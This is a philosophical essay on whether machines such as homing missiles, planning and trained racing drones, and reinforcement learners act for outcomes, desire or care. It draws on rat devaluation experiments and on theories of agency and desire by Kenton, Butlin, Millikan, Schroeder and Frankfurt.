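The same idea gives a test for machines. A system acts for the sake of an outcome only if it would act differently if its action stopped producing that outcome or the outcome lost its value. Ordinary flights don't test a missile in this way, because turning left does bring it closer to an aircraft on its left. A tester has to break that connection and give the missile a fair chance to detect the break, since even the woman will press the button of a broken lift until she finds out it is broken.

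### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) imagines a robot that rolls forward a little at a time, sweeping the scene with a camera. If the image contains enough blue, the robot stops, fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Anyone watching would think its goal was to rid the world of blue objects.

Alexander then imagines the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram without effect, and it does the same on every later visit. Next, he imagines a colour-inverting lens over the camera, which makes the robot fire at yellow objects. The robot does nothing to stop anyone from fitting the lens or to correct for it afterwards.

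He concludes that calling the robot a blue-minimizer was a mistake. In his terms, it is a "behavior-executor", which carries out its program whatever the result, and not a "utility-maximizer", which chooses the actions that best promote what it values. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the robot's builders.

A reader named Richard objected that this is like saying the robot has no goal because it is made of atoms. He thought a goal is whatever a control system controls, and that this robot controls the number of blue objects by reducing it to zero. On his view, a blue object that the laser can't destroy is a disturbance too large for the robot to overcome, like a heat source too strong for a thermostat to keep the temperature steady. The robot doesn't look for better ways to destroy blue objects, but that would be a further goal, which perhaps only its designers had.

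Alexander replied that a robot with a real goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because otherwise more terrorists would survive. That test seems too demanding, since a hungry dog wants its dinner but wouldn't resist an injection on the grounds that the drug would take away its appetite. The hologram is a fairer test because the robot would only have to detect that firing wasn't working to pass it.

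Richard was right that having a program doesn't rule out having a goal, but his account fits a homing missile better than it fits this robot. The missile's seeker keeps tracking the target, so the result of each turn affects the next one. The robot fires and moves on, whether or not the blue object is still there.

Another reader imagined a robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, prefers grids with fewer blue cells, and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot. This robot chooses its actions by their predicted outcomes, but it would fire at the hologram forever because no failure changes its prediction. The hologram test can therefore only show whether a machine responds to the outcomes that actually occur, not whether it compares outcomes internally.

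### Reversing the fins

Suppose a missile normally removes half its aiming error with each correction, but a mechanic has connected its fins the wrong way round, so that a command to turn left turns it right. Each correction now adds half the error instead, so an error of 8 degrees grows to 12, then 18, then 27.

Every new measurement is evidence that something is wrong with the fins, but the missile uses it only to set the size of the next turn, and its steering rule stays the same.

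A more elaborate controller could also estimate the effect of its fins. Its estimate starts at +1, meaning that a command to turn one degree left turns the nose one degree left. With the target 8 degrees to the left, the controller commands a turn of 4 degrees left, but the nose swings 4 degrees right, which increases the error to 12 degrees. The controller compares the command with the result and changes its estimate to −1. It then commands a turn of 6 degrees right, which turns the nose 6 degrees left and halves the error.

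| Fins | Errors under the fixed rule (degrees) | Errors when the controller re-estimates (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Connected correctly | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| Reversed | 8, 12, 18, 27 | 8, 12, 6, 3 |

Nobody could tell the two missiles apart by watching ordinary flights. They differ only when turning no longer has its usual effect.

In a real flight, a gust of wind could also push the nose the wrong way, so a single bad turn proves little. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) describes a controller that keeps several models of the system it controls and reweights them as evidence comes in. Suppose the missile's controller starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the fins are connected correctly, and each turn it observes is ten times as likely if they are reversed. After two turns the odds are even, and after three they are 10 to 1 that the fins are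 reversed.

The controller must not count its own commands as evidence. Suppose it commands a left turn based on the assumption that the fins work normally. That command is more likely if the assumption is true, so treating it as an observation would increase the assumption's weight merely because the controller had acted on it. The paper avoids this by treating past actions as interventions, so only their results can change the weights.

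The missile's recovery shows that its turns depend on the effect of turning. Under the fixed rule, the missile turns left because its engineers knew that this would reduce the error, but with the re-estimating controller it stops turning left when this no longer reduces the error. This makes the missile harder to defeat.

A missile that re-estimates what its fins do is still carrying out a fixed conditional policy, although the policy's inputs include earlier turns and their results. It also corrects only the error that its seeker measures. It therefore responds when its turns stop producing a hit, but not when a hit loses its value. If someone removed the warhead before launch, a hit would achieve almost nothing, but the missile would fly exactly as before, with or without re-estimation.

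### Rats that press a lever for food

Psychologists can make food lose its value for a rat, though it is hard to say what it would mean for a hit to lose its value for a missile. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food for free. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put some off the food they had pressed for and others off the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, those that had gone off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

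Testing the rats without food is essential. If food still arrived, a rat might press less simply because each press now produced something disgusting. Without food, the illness can reduce pressing only if the rat combines two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is bad.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a later version of the procedure. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free rewards, and immediately afterwards the experimenters injected one group with lithium chloride and the other with saline. A day after the last injection, both groups could press the lever for ten minutes but received no reward. The next day, the experimenters restored the reward for 15 minutes to check that the lithium chloride group no longer liked it.

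Rats do not always pass this test. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food if they had earned it about 100 times in training, but not if they had earned it about 500 times. Psychologists call the second kind of pressing a habit, meaning that the lever prompts the rat to press whatever the food is now worth.

The way a rat earns its reward may matter too. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, rats pressed for sugar water, with or without alcohol. For some, a press paid off only after an unpredictable wait, and for others, after an unpredictable number of presses. The experimenters then made some rats in each group ill after the drink, and others ill at a different time:

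| Reward | What a payment depended on | Rats ill after the drink | Rats ill at another time | Did the rats ill after the drink press less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar and alcohol | Time | 17 | 13 | No clear difference (P = 0.53) |
| Sugar | Time | 17 | 11 | Yes (P = 0.026) |
| Sugar and alcohol | Number of presses | 16 | 13 | Yes (P = 0.039) |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the illness had no effect on pressing. When the experimenters compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference in how much the illness affected pressing (P = 0.25 for adding alcohol and 0.16 for the way of earning it). The results are therefore only weak evidence that rats form habits when they work for alcohol and the rewards depend on time.

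Habits can still be precise. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals. After the experimenters put some of the rats off the food, those rats still pressed mainly the correct lever for each signal, and they pressed as much as the others. This resembles a missile that responds accurately to its seeker, whatever a hit would achieve. But when presses produced food again, the rats that had been put off it pressed less than the others. A missile with a fixed rule has no comparable way to change.

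A rat may also keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that the food has lost its value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained rats while they were hungry and tested them when they were less hungry. Being less hungry made no detectable difference to their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A rat apparently has to learn from experience that a pellet is worth less to it when it isn't very hungry. Failing the test once therefore doesn't prove that the pressing is a habit.

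The evidence that longer training produces habits is weaker in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a button for a snack even after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they tried to produce habits through longer training in five experiments and failed each time. People clearly have habits, but a few days of training in a laboratory may not reliably create them.

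The same person or animal can therefore do some things for their outcome and others out of habit. During a power cut, Nora may flip the light switch out of habit as she walks into the kitchen, then look for a candle because she knows the switch won't work. The test applies to particular pieces of behaviour, so its result for one action may not hold for her others. A machine might likewise pass it for some of its behaviour and fail it for the rest.

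### Counting the designers

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the first half of the test to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

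0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance is only 0.30. The equivalent of reversing a missile's fins is to change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances then swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the change will try to go left.

The method can also distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues only as a means. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it was pursuing its position only as a way to get cheese. If it keeps adjusting, it was pursuing the position for its own sake.

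Kenton and colleagues then consider a thermostat whose heater someone has changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Together, the thermostat and the process that created it do adapt, so they count as an agent.

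If a fault in the plans reversed the fins of every missile of one model, each missile would keep turning the wrong way until it missed. The engineers would study the failed test flights and correct the wiring. A missile with a fixed rule is therefore not an agent, but the missile and its engineers together are. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

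The missile and its engineers adapt as a whole, but the engineers do the adapting, so this doesn't mean that the missile is an agent. A larger system can adapt even if some of its parts don't. For example, a bridge and its engineers also adapt as a whole, since the engineers would have built a longer bridge over a wider river, but this doesn't mean that the bridge was trying to reach the other bank.

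Kenton and colleagues accept that the result also depends on which variables an observer includes in the model. If a model of the mouse includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the method will identify the position as the mouse's goal. If a model of the engineers includes hits but not the damage from them, hitting will look like the engineers' final aim. The measures of agency based on prediction depended on such choices too.

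By their definition, a rat that presses out of habit can still be an agent, because they consider what a system does once it has had time to learn about a change. The devaluation test measures what a rat does before pressing has earned it the devalued food again. The rats that ignored the devaluation at first did press less once food returned, so their habit responded to its results, though slowly, whereas the missile's fixed rule never changes in response to what it brings about.

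### Planning drones and trained drones

A drone's steering rule can also come from planning or from training. Racing drones are a clear example of both, because their task is simply to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible.

A planning drone has a model that predicts where each command will take it. Many times a second, it scores possible sequences of commands by how quickly they would get it through the gates, and begins the best one. A simple homing missile doesn't compare alternatives in this way. If the drone's operators tell it that the third gate no longer counts, it immediately plans a route that skips that gate.

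Suppose, however, that someone reverses the drone's controls. If its model is fixed, it will keep predicting that a command to turn left turns it left, and it will crash even though it compares predicted outcomes. The robot that represented the world as a grid had the same problem. If the drone corrects its model using what happens in flight, it can recover.

The drone's response to the missing gate also differs from the rat's response to the illness. Becoming ill after eating the food lowered its value to the rat. The drone changes its route because a person changed its scoring rule, and nothing that happens to the drone in flight can make a gate worth less.

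Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich, is an example of the trained kind. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. In simulation, Swift's network earned reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping the gate in view, and lost reward for crashing. The developers then froze the network, so that the numbers in it no longer changed, and used it to fly the real drone.

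A frozen network of this kind turns measurements into commands without predicting where they will lead. If someone reversed its controls, it would carry on as trained and crash. If a gate stopped counting, it would fly through it anyway. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different network in a different world, but that the frozen network in general is not. (There can be exceptions. A network with a memory, trained on thousands of simulated drones including some with reversed controls, might detect the reversal in flight and compensate, even though its numbers stayed fixed.)

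Patrick Butlin disagrees about frozen networks in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022). He argues that whether something is an agent depends on why it produces its outputs. An agent must have learned to produce them through a process that was sensitive to their effects on what came next and that promoted success over a whole episode. A frozen network, which no longer learns, can meet this condition because its past learning still explains what it does.

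Butlin illustrates this with two programs, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to label photographs by comparing each label it gave with the correct one. Its label for one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari video games, where each move affects the situation the player faces next. It had to learn that a move that scores nothing now can make a high score possible later. Butlin counts DQN as an agent, but not AlexNet.

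DQN keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

reward now + discount × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate

Suppose that a racing drone trained in this way brakes before a sharp turn and earns no reward at that moment. Its old estimate for braking was 4, its best estimate for the situation after braking is 10, and the discount, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate for braking goes up. Over many attempts, credit for getting through the gate passes back to the braking that made it possible. The drone ends up braking because braking leads to success, even if it no longer predicts anything when it brakes. (Swift's developers used a different learning method, but it also rewarded success over a whole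 flight.)

The two accounts disagree about more than the frozen network:

| Racing drone | What happens if its controls are reversed | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with a fixed model from its engineers | It crashes | Not an agent, unless giving it a new model counts as informing it | Not an agent |
| Plans with a model that it learns and corrects | It can recover | Agent | Agent |
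| Uses a frozen network trained by reinforcement learning | It crashes | Not an agent, though the training process is | Agent |

Butlin holds that the drone with a fixed model is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Whether it is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition is less clear. A person who is told that her controls are reversed gains information and remains the same agent. Loading a corrected model into a drone might be similar, or it might be more like replacing a part.

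If engineers recorded everything the trained drone does and used the recordings to train a second network to copy it, correcting each command separately, the copy could fly identically and crash in the same circumstances. Butlin accepts that, on his view, only the original would be an agent, because the copy's own training did not depend on where its commands led.

This is hard to accept if we call something an agent in order to predict what it will do, since the two drones will do the same things. It makes more sense if we want to explain why a drone behaves as it does, or what counts as success for it. Butlin wants his account to do both. He thinks that a history of selection or learning can give a part a function, as the heart has the function of pumping blood, without giving it a goal. In his view, a whole system acquires goals only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what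 they would lead to.

It isn't obvious that the drone Swift has such a history of learning, because its network was trained in a simulation and the developers then copied the finished network onto the drone. Butlin says his claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms, so one could argue that the drone never learned anything. But if the copied network keeps its history, it is harder to explain why a missile doesn't inherit the history of its engineers' test flights. Butlin's best answer is probably that the engineers learned from those flights, whereas the network itself changed during training. A simple missile would then have parts with functions but no goal.

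The missile that re-estimates the effect of its fins arguably meets Butlin's conditions, although it learns only which way its fins turn it. During the flight, it learns how its commands affect what it measures next, and it uses this to reduce the error over the rest of the flight.

Butlin adds that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act for a goal rather than from habit. A drone that has stopped learning can therefore be an agent in his sense even if everything it does resembles a habit. The rat presses and the drone brakes because those actions were rewarded in the past. But the rat will press less once it has tasted the food again and found it disgusting, while the drone will keep flying through gates that no longer count until someone retrains it.

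## What desiring and caring require

When Nora wants tea, she tends to put the kettle on, or at least feel an urge to. She also tends to like the thought of tea, dislike going without it, keep thinking about it, and see having a cup as a good idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on most theories of desire, the desire consists in one item from a list like this, and the others are its usual effects.

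Machines are a better test of these theories than Nora because she has everything on the list, but a machine can have one item without the rest. The simple heat-seeking missile follows a fixed steering rule, while the planning drone chooses its commands by scoring their predicted results.

### Dispositions to act

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The most widely held theory of desire develops this thought. In its simplest form, the theory is that to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Someone can therefore want something without trying to get it. Janet may crave a mango but not enough to walk to the shop, and she still has the disposition because she would get one if it were less trouble.

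The missile satisfies this simple version, since it is disposed to turn in ways that bring about a hit. But a woman with a stutter also satisfies it, since she is disposed to speak in a way that brings about stuttering. It would be wrong to conclude that she wants to stutter.

Most defenders of the theory therefore add beliefs. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This explains why a failed action can still show what someone wanted. Suppose Nora spoons coffee into the teapot from a tin that she believes contains tea. Her action would have made tea if her belief had been true.

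To apply Stalnaker's definition to a missile, we have to know what the missile believes. Suppose that it might believe either that its fins work normally or that someone has connected them the wrong way round. What it should command then depends on both the belief and the desire:

| | Believes its fins work | Believes its fins are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants to hit the aircraft** | A turn towards it | A turn away from it |
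| **Wants to miss the aircraft** | A turn away from it | A turn towards it |

A simple missile always commands a turn towards the aircraft. It would do this if it wanted to hit and believed its fins worked, but also if it wanted to miss and believed they were reversed. The two cases can't be separated by treating the seeker's signal as the missile's belief and N, the fixed number in its steering rule, as its desire. Changing N from 4 to −4 would make the missile command turns away from the aircraft, but that could be a change in what it wants or in what it believes about its fins. The missile has a disposition but no beliefs separate from it, so it has no definite desire under Stalnaker's definition.

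The missile that re-estimates the effect of its fins is different because it stores the estimate separately from its rule for reducing the error. The estimate can change while the rule stays the same, so the missile behaves as if it had a constant desire and a changing belief. A single stored number is enough to make this difference, so the difference may not be very deep.

The planning drone passes this test more easily. Its model functions as its beliefs and its scoring rule as its desires, and engineers can change either one without changing the other. Stalnaker's definition even covers a drone whose controls have been reversed and whose model can't update to reflect this. The drone crashes, but its commands would have taken it through the gates if its model had been accurate, so by this definition it wanted to get through them.

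The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker once argued that no machine could act, because forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this" with approval, which takes a self-consciousness that no programmed machine could have. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, objects that a caveman who needed such a thought before climbing a tree to escape a tiger would lose valuable time. He prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which people act intentionally when a favourable attitude towards an outcome and a belief about how to get it cause the action in the right way. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view without any concept of itself, as when it wants a bone, believes the bone is over there, and so digs there. The drone's score and model produce its commands in a similar way. If the drone has no desires, it is probably not because it can't think about itself.

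### Signals that report and command at once

Anscombe also pointed out that a grocery list can have two uses. If it is a shopping list and the bag doesn't match it, the mistake is in the bag, but if it is an inventory of what someone has bought, the mistake is in the list. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls the first use directive and the second descriptive, and classes desires as directive and beliefs as descriptive. She argues that some simpler signals are both at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu, an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

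Millikan's first example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. It means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to the action, without a chick forming a belief about the food, recalling that it wants to eat and then working out what to do. The chicks therefore go wherever the hen finds food.

The signal from a missile's seeker works in the same way. If the line of sight to the target turns left at 0.01 radians per second, the signal both indicates that turn and steers the missile left in proportion to it. In Millikan's examples, variations in the surroundings translate directly into variations in behaviour, and the formula for proportional navigation performs this translation almost literally.

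A pushmi-pullyu signal is more primitive than a belief joined to a desire. A creature that keeps descriptions and goals separate can't use either until it combines them, through what Millikan calls practical inference. But it can store information it has no use for yet, and it can have a goal before it knows how to reach it.

An animal that stores beliefs and desires separately can also combine them in new ways. If it remembers where ten things are and has five things it might want to do with any of them, it can put together fifty courses of action from fifteen stored items. With pushmi-pullyu signals alone, it would need fifty of them, each with its own connection to behaviour. Nora, for example, can use her knowledge of where her kettle is to make tea, to pack the kettle when she moves house or to keep a child away from it.

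The planning drone can use the stored position of a gate to fly through it, go round it or land beside it, depending on its scoring rule. The missile can't use the information that a hot source is drifting left in such varied ways. An engineer would have to build another connection between the seeker and the fins for the missile to keep away from the source or wait until the source has landed.

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, meaning that they both describe and direct, then the wider theory that includes Millikan's account implies that all representations are. Human beliefs and desires would then be pushmi-pullyu too, and the term would no longer distinguish Nora from a missile. They would still differ in whether one stored item can combine with many goals, and an engineer can check that without a theory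 of representation. Millikan also thinks that human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu. An intention to leave at six makes a person leave and lets her plan around having left. Having pushmi-pullyu representations therefore doesn't show that something lacks desires, although a simple missile has no other kind.

A stricter condition would exclude even the command in the seeker's signal. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state represents an outcome to be achieved only if the state can help to achieve that outcome through different behaviours. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner meets this condition, because it could lead someone to go to a shop, a neighbour or the garden. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract does not meet it, and Ward calls such a state a trigger. The seeker's signal is also a trigger by this standard,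 because each value of the signal always produces the same turn at a given closing speed.

A simple missile's steering circuit, taken as a whole, arguably meets one of Ward's conditions, because it reaches aircraft by many different turns. But Ward also requires, roughly, that small changes in the state make matching changes in the outcome, and the circuit has no setting that would make the missile pass, say, three metres behind the aircraft. The drone's stored gate position meets both conditions. It can lead to a left turn, a right turn or a climb, and if an engineer shifts the stored position by a metre, the drone will cross a metre further over, whichever way it approaches.

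### Acting without wanting

The planning drone therefore has separate states that function as beliefs and desires. *On Desire 2018. Part 02* takes a case from the philosopher Graham Oddie that bears on whether such states are enough for desire. A demon plants a chip in the brain of a man called Radioman. The chip makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He doesn't have to enjoy the sound, want to hear the news or see any point in what he is doing.

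Radioman has genuine beliefs, and he is disposed to do what would get radios turned on if those beliefs were true. Yet it seems odd to say that he wants them on. This is a stronger objection than the stutter because adding beliefs doesn't remove it. A defender can insist that Radioman has a desire, though a strange one that the chip gave him. But then the planning drone may be just a very capable Radioman, and someone who doubts that Radioman wants anything will also doubt that the drone does.

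Some desires don't seem to involve a disposition to act. *Are there passive desires?* (Wall 2009) discusses a person who wants a committee to choose him without his doing anything, and a parent who wants her child to pass an exam without help. Acting on these desires would prevent them from being satisfied. The theory's defenders can say that the disposition exists but that sensible people don't act on it. Weapons have plenty of dispositions to act, so these cases matter less for the drone than the question of what Radioman lacks.

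### What rewards a system

One possible answer is that turning on a radio does not reward Radioman. Fred Dretske held that what a creature desires determines which outcomes reward it, and so which behaviour it learns to repeat. Water rewards a thirsty rat, so if pressing a lever produces water, the rat learns to press it more often. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory, in which desiring an outcome means using representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

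Schroeder thinks that a single brain system, which releases the chemical dopamine, causes the actions, pleasures and much of the thinking that we associate with desire. He also thinks that the system's output is a learning signal. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan supports this with an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the areas that release dopamine. The parts of the rats' brains that process sound reorganised to pick up that tone better. This didn't happen when the researchers blocked the dopamine receptors there.

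Schroeder holds that desire is this learning mechanism in roughly the way that water is H₂O. People wanted things before they knew about the mechanism, just as they drank water before they knew any chemistry.

On both Dretske's and Schroeder's theories, a missile with a fixed rule has no desires, because it learns nothing from hits or misses. The planning drone has none either, even if it corrects its model in flight. It learns from errors in its predictions about where its commands will take it, but getting through a gate doesn't strengthen whatever it did just before. So the machine that best fits Stalnaker's definition has no desires on the theories that tie desire to reward.

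The case for desire is stronger for machines that learn by reinforcement. Tan considers a standard design in which one part of a program chooses actions and another evaluates how well they are turning out, and concludes that such a program can plausibly have desires, even without consciousness or a body.

This requirement may be too easy to meet. A student could write a dozen-line program that chooses between two buttons, A and B, with chances proportional to two stored numbers. Both numbers start at 1. Whenever a light comes on, the program adds 1 to the number for the button it has just pressed. If only A turns on the light, then after nine presses of A the numbers are 10 and 1, and the program has a 10 in 11 chance of pressing A next. It learns from the light, but few people would say it wants the light on.

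Schroeder can reply that the program has to represent the light, and that a signal that only causes an addition doesn't represent anything. Tan also needs a theory of representation, to show that a learning program treats something as a reward. How many machines have desires then depends on what representation requires. If a bare signal is enough, the dozen-line program wants the light on, but if much more is required, many learning machines, like the missile, have no desires.

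If desire requires an outcome to drive learning, the racing drone Swift stopped wanting to reach the gates when its developers froze its network after training. The same would be true of a person who lost the ability to learn. But if an injury left Nora unable to learn from rewards, and she still got up each morning, said she wanted tea and made some, it would be hard to deny that she wanted it.

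The theory also allows desires that do nothing except drive learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a creature that desires sunny days but neither feels good about them nor does anything to bring them about. Schroeder has to say that such cases seem absurd only because we know desire by its usual effects. That reply is reasonable if desire is a natural kind, like water, but it is unclear whether desire is one.

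### Pleasure and seeming good

Radioman also seems to get no pleasure from the radios. On the simplest pleasure-based theory of desire, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be.

Galen Strawson defended this theory with an imaginary species, the Weather Watchers. They can't move, but light showers delight them and thunderstorms frighten them. They seem to want some kinds of weather and not others, although they aren't disposed to do anything about it. One could reply that they would act if they were able to. Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if we allow such broad conditions, anyone with a desire will automatically have a disposition to act, and the claim that desires involve dispositions will be true but uninformative.

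A simple missile has no part whose job is to produce pleasure or displeasure, and its flight gives us no reason to think it feels either. The planning drone has a score that rises as its predicted route improves. Engineers may call this score a reward, but that doesn't make it a pleasure. If a machine did feel something when it got through a gate, it could count as having a desire under this theory, but watching it fly wouldn't be enough to show that it felt anything.

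The most serious objection is that the theory may have things the wrong way round. According to *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, most philosophers explain pleasure by desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, we can't also explain desire by pleasure without going in a circle. (The post itself rejects the majority view and argues that pleasures carry information about what is good for the creature.)

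There is also evidence that people can want something without enjoying it. Tan describes a study in which people with a heroin addiction could earn morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for doses as small as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water.

Other philosophers, including Dennis Stampe and Oddie, suggest that to desire something is for it to seem good, much as a face may look like a particular person's even to someone who knows that it isn't. This is different from believing that it is good, since people often believe that something is good without wanting it. Stampe argues that one can consistently say "I believe it's good, but it doesn't seem good to me", but not "I want it, but it doesn't seem good to me". This view also explains the Radioman case, since having the radio on doesn't seem good to him.

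The missile doesn't rank outcomes, so nothing appears good to it. The planning drone does rank them, but that doesn't show that the route with the highest score appears best to it. A phone also ranks the routes to a restaurant, and the fastest route doesn't appear good to the phone. A defender of the theory might answer that the drone's ranking, unlike the phone's, controls what the device does. That answer would bring the theory very close to the dispositional one and give it the same trouble with Radioman.

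Rats are also a problem for this theory. They seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that anything appears good to them in the sense the theory requires. If rats can want something without its appearing good to them in that sense, perhaps people can too.

According to holistic theories, to desire something is to have enough of the usual features of desire, none of which is essential. The missile has few of these features beyond a disposition to bring about hits. The planning drone has that disposition and a ranking of outcomes, and Nora has nearly all of the features. The threshold for having enough is vague, so the drone could be a borderline case.

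### McShea on wants as physical structures

Daniel McShea, a biologist who has written widely on goal-directedness, locates wanting in a physical arrangement. In *Teleology*, on his website, he imagines a purely logical being that meets a charging bear. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it feels no fear and does nothing, because no set of facts implies that it should care. McShea takes the point from David Hume, who held that reason only finds ways to satisfy the passions.

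*Machine wanting* concludes that a machine of pure logic would never want anything. But the planning drone isn't purely logical. Its model is like the being's knowledge about the bear and would never produce a command by itself. The scoring rule, which doesn't follow from any facts in the model, makes the drone prefer one route to another. Hume's argument therefore leaves open whether the scoring rule amounts to a want.

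McShea argues that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller thing moving within a larger field that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the target ship. Because the sound guides the torpedo wherever it is, the torpedo can head for the ship from different starting points (plasticity) and return to its course after straying (persistence). The torpedo must also have some freedom to stray, or there would be nothing to correct. For a heat-seeking missile, the field would be the infrared radiation around the aircraft.

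He suggests that human wants have the same structure inside the brain. On the way to post a letter, he might stop to buy a newspaper, take a phone call and drive round a closed road, but the want persists and keeps bringing him back to the errand. He notes in support that wants change more slowly than thoughts and that we can't remove them by deciding to. He acknowledges that this is speculation.

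On this view, the missile is goal-directed, but the field that directs it comes from the aircraft, so the missile is a poor candidate for having a want of its own. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) similarly distinguish being goal-directed, which needs only an outside field, from being self-directed. They argue that systems with the right internal hierarchy are capable of agency. The planning drone has something like this hierarchy, because its scoring rule stays the same while the plans beneath it change many times a second. *Machine wanting* allows that the larger structure could in principle be virtual, so ordinary computers might simulate wants, but it gives reasons to think a physical structure would work better.

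The proposal's weakness is that nesting is very common. A marble in a bowl also lies within a larger structure that brings it back from wherever it rolls. McShea can answer that the marble has too little freedom, but then he has to specify how much is enough. McShea and Babcock might welcome this result, since they question whether systems divide neatly into those that can intend or prefer and those that can't. But even if all wants were nested structures, there could still be nested structures that aren't wants.

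### Caring about an outcome

None of these theories requires that a system have anything to gain or lose. Suppose that the planning drone gets 10 points for flying through a gate and loses 100 if it crashes, and that it predicts a 20 per cent chance of crashing on the way to a difficult gate. The expected score for trying is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

Skipping the gate scores zero, so the drone skips it. If its operators raise the value of the gate to 1,000 points, the expected score becomes:

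0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 100 = 780

Now the drone goes for the gate. On a dispositional theory, its desire has become much stronger, because the usual measure of a desire's strength is what one would do or give up to satisfy it. The operators could also make the desire last ten years by leaving the setting in place. But getting through the gate would benefit the drone no more than it did when the gate was worth 10 points.

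A person can have a strong and lasting desire without caring about its object. A man might want a cigarette after lunch every day for thirty years, yet gladly take a pill that ended the craving. He doesn't meet Frankfurt's stricter condition for caring about smoking, because he would rather lose the desire and so has no commitment to it. But someone who cares about her garden would be sorry to find that she no longer wanted to look after it.

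Frankfurt gives a more extreme example in his lectures. A man who loves his son suddenly feels a desire to kill him. The desire is real and could be powerful, but it horrifies him, and he does all he can to avoid acting on it. If he did act on it, he would get what he desired but lose what he cared about most. A person can therefore stand to lose by satisfying his strongest desire.

Caring also involves other attitudes. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring about a person as a pattern that includes acting for their sake, noticing what affects them, fearing for them when they are in danger and feeling relief when things turn out well. These attitudes support each other, so it would be strange to fear for a friend and feel no relief on learning that she was safe. Raising one number in the drone's scoring rule changes which routes it takes but doesn't produce a pattern like this.

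Engineers could try to build a commitment into the drone by giving it extra points for keeping its scoring rule unchanged, so that it rejected any attempt to replace the rule. This seems like little more than a lock on the settings, even though the drone would, in a sense, want to go on wanting to fly through gates, as Frankfurt's stricter condition seems to require. Frankfurt would probably answer that a rule about another rule is not enough to meet the condition. He describes the ability to take a view of one's own desires as a division within consciousness, in which people step back from what is going on in their minds and approve or disapprove of it. If so, the drone would have to be conscious before it could care in his sense, however many rules its engineers added.

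On the looser definition, to care about an outcome is to stand to gain or lose by it, which doesn't require any view of one's own desires. Frankfurt's lectures describe an insect that someone is trying to swat. It doesn't reason, but it keeps adjusting its escape to what the person does, much as a missile keeps adjusting its course to an aircraft. The insect's adjustments make it less likely to die, while the missile's lead to its destruction. It is hard to see what a missile could lose, but the insect clearly has something to lose, whether or not its needs as a living thing explain why.

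### Which disagreements are about the machine

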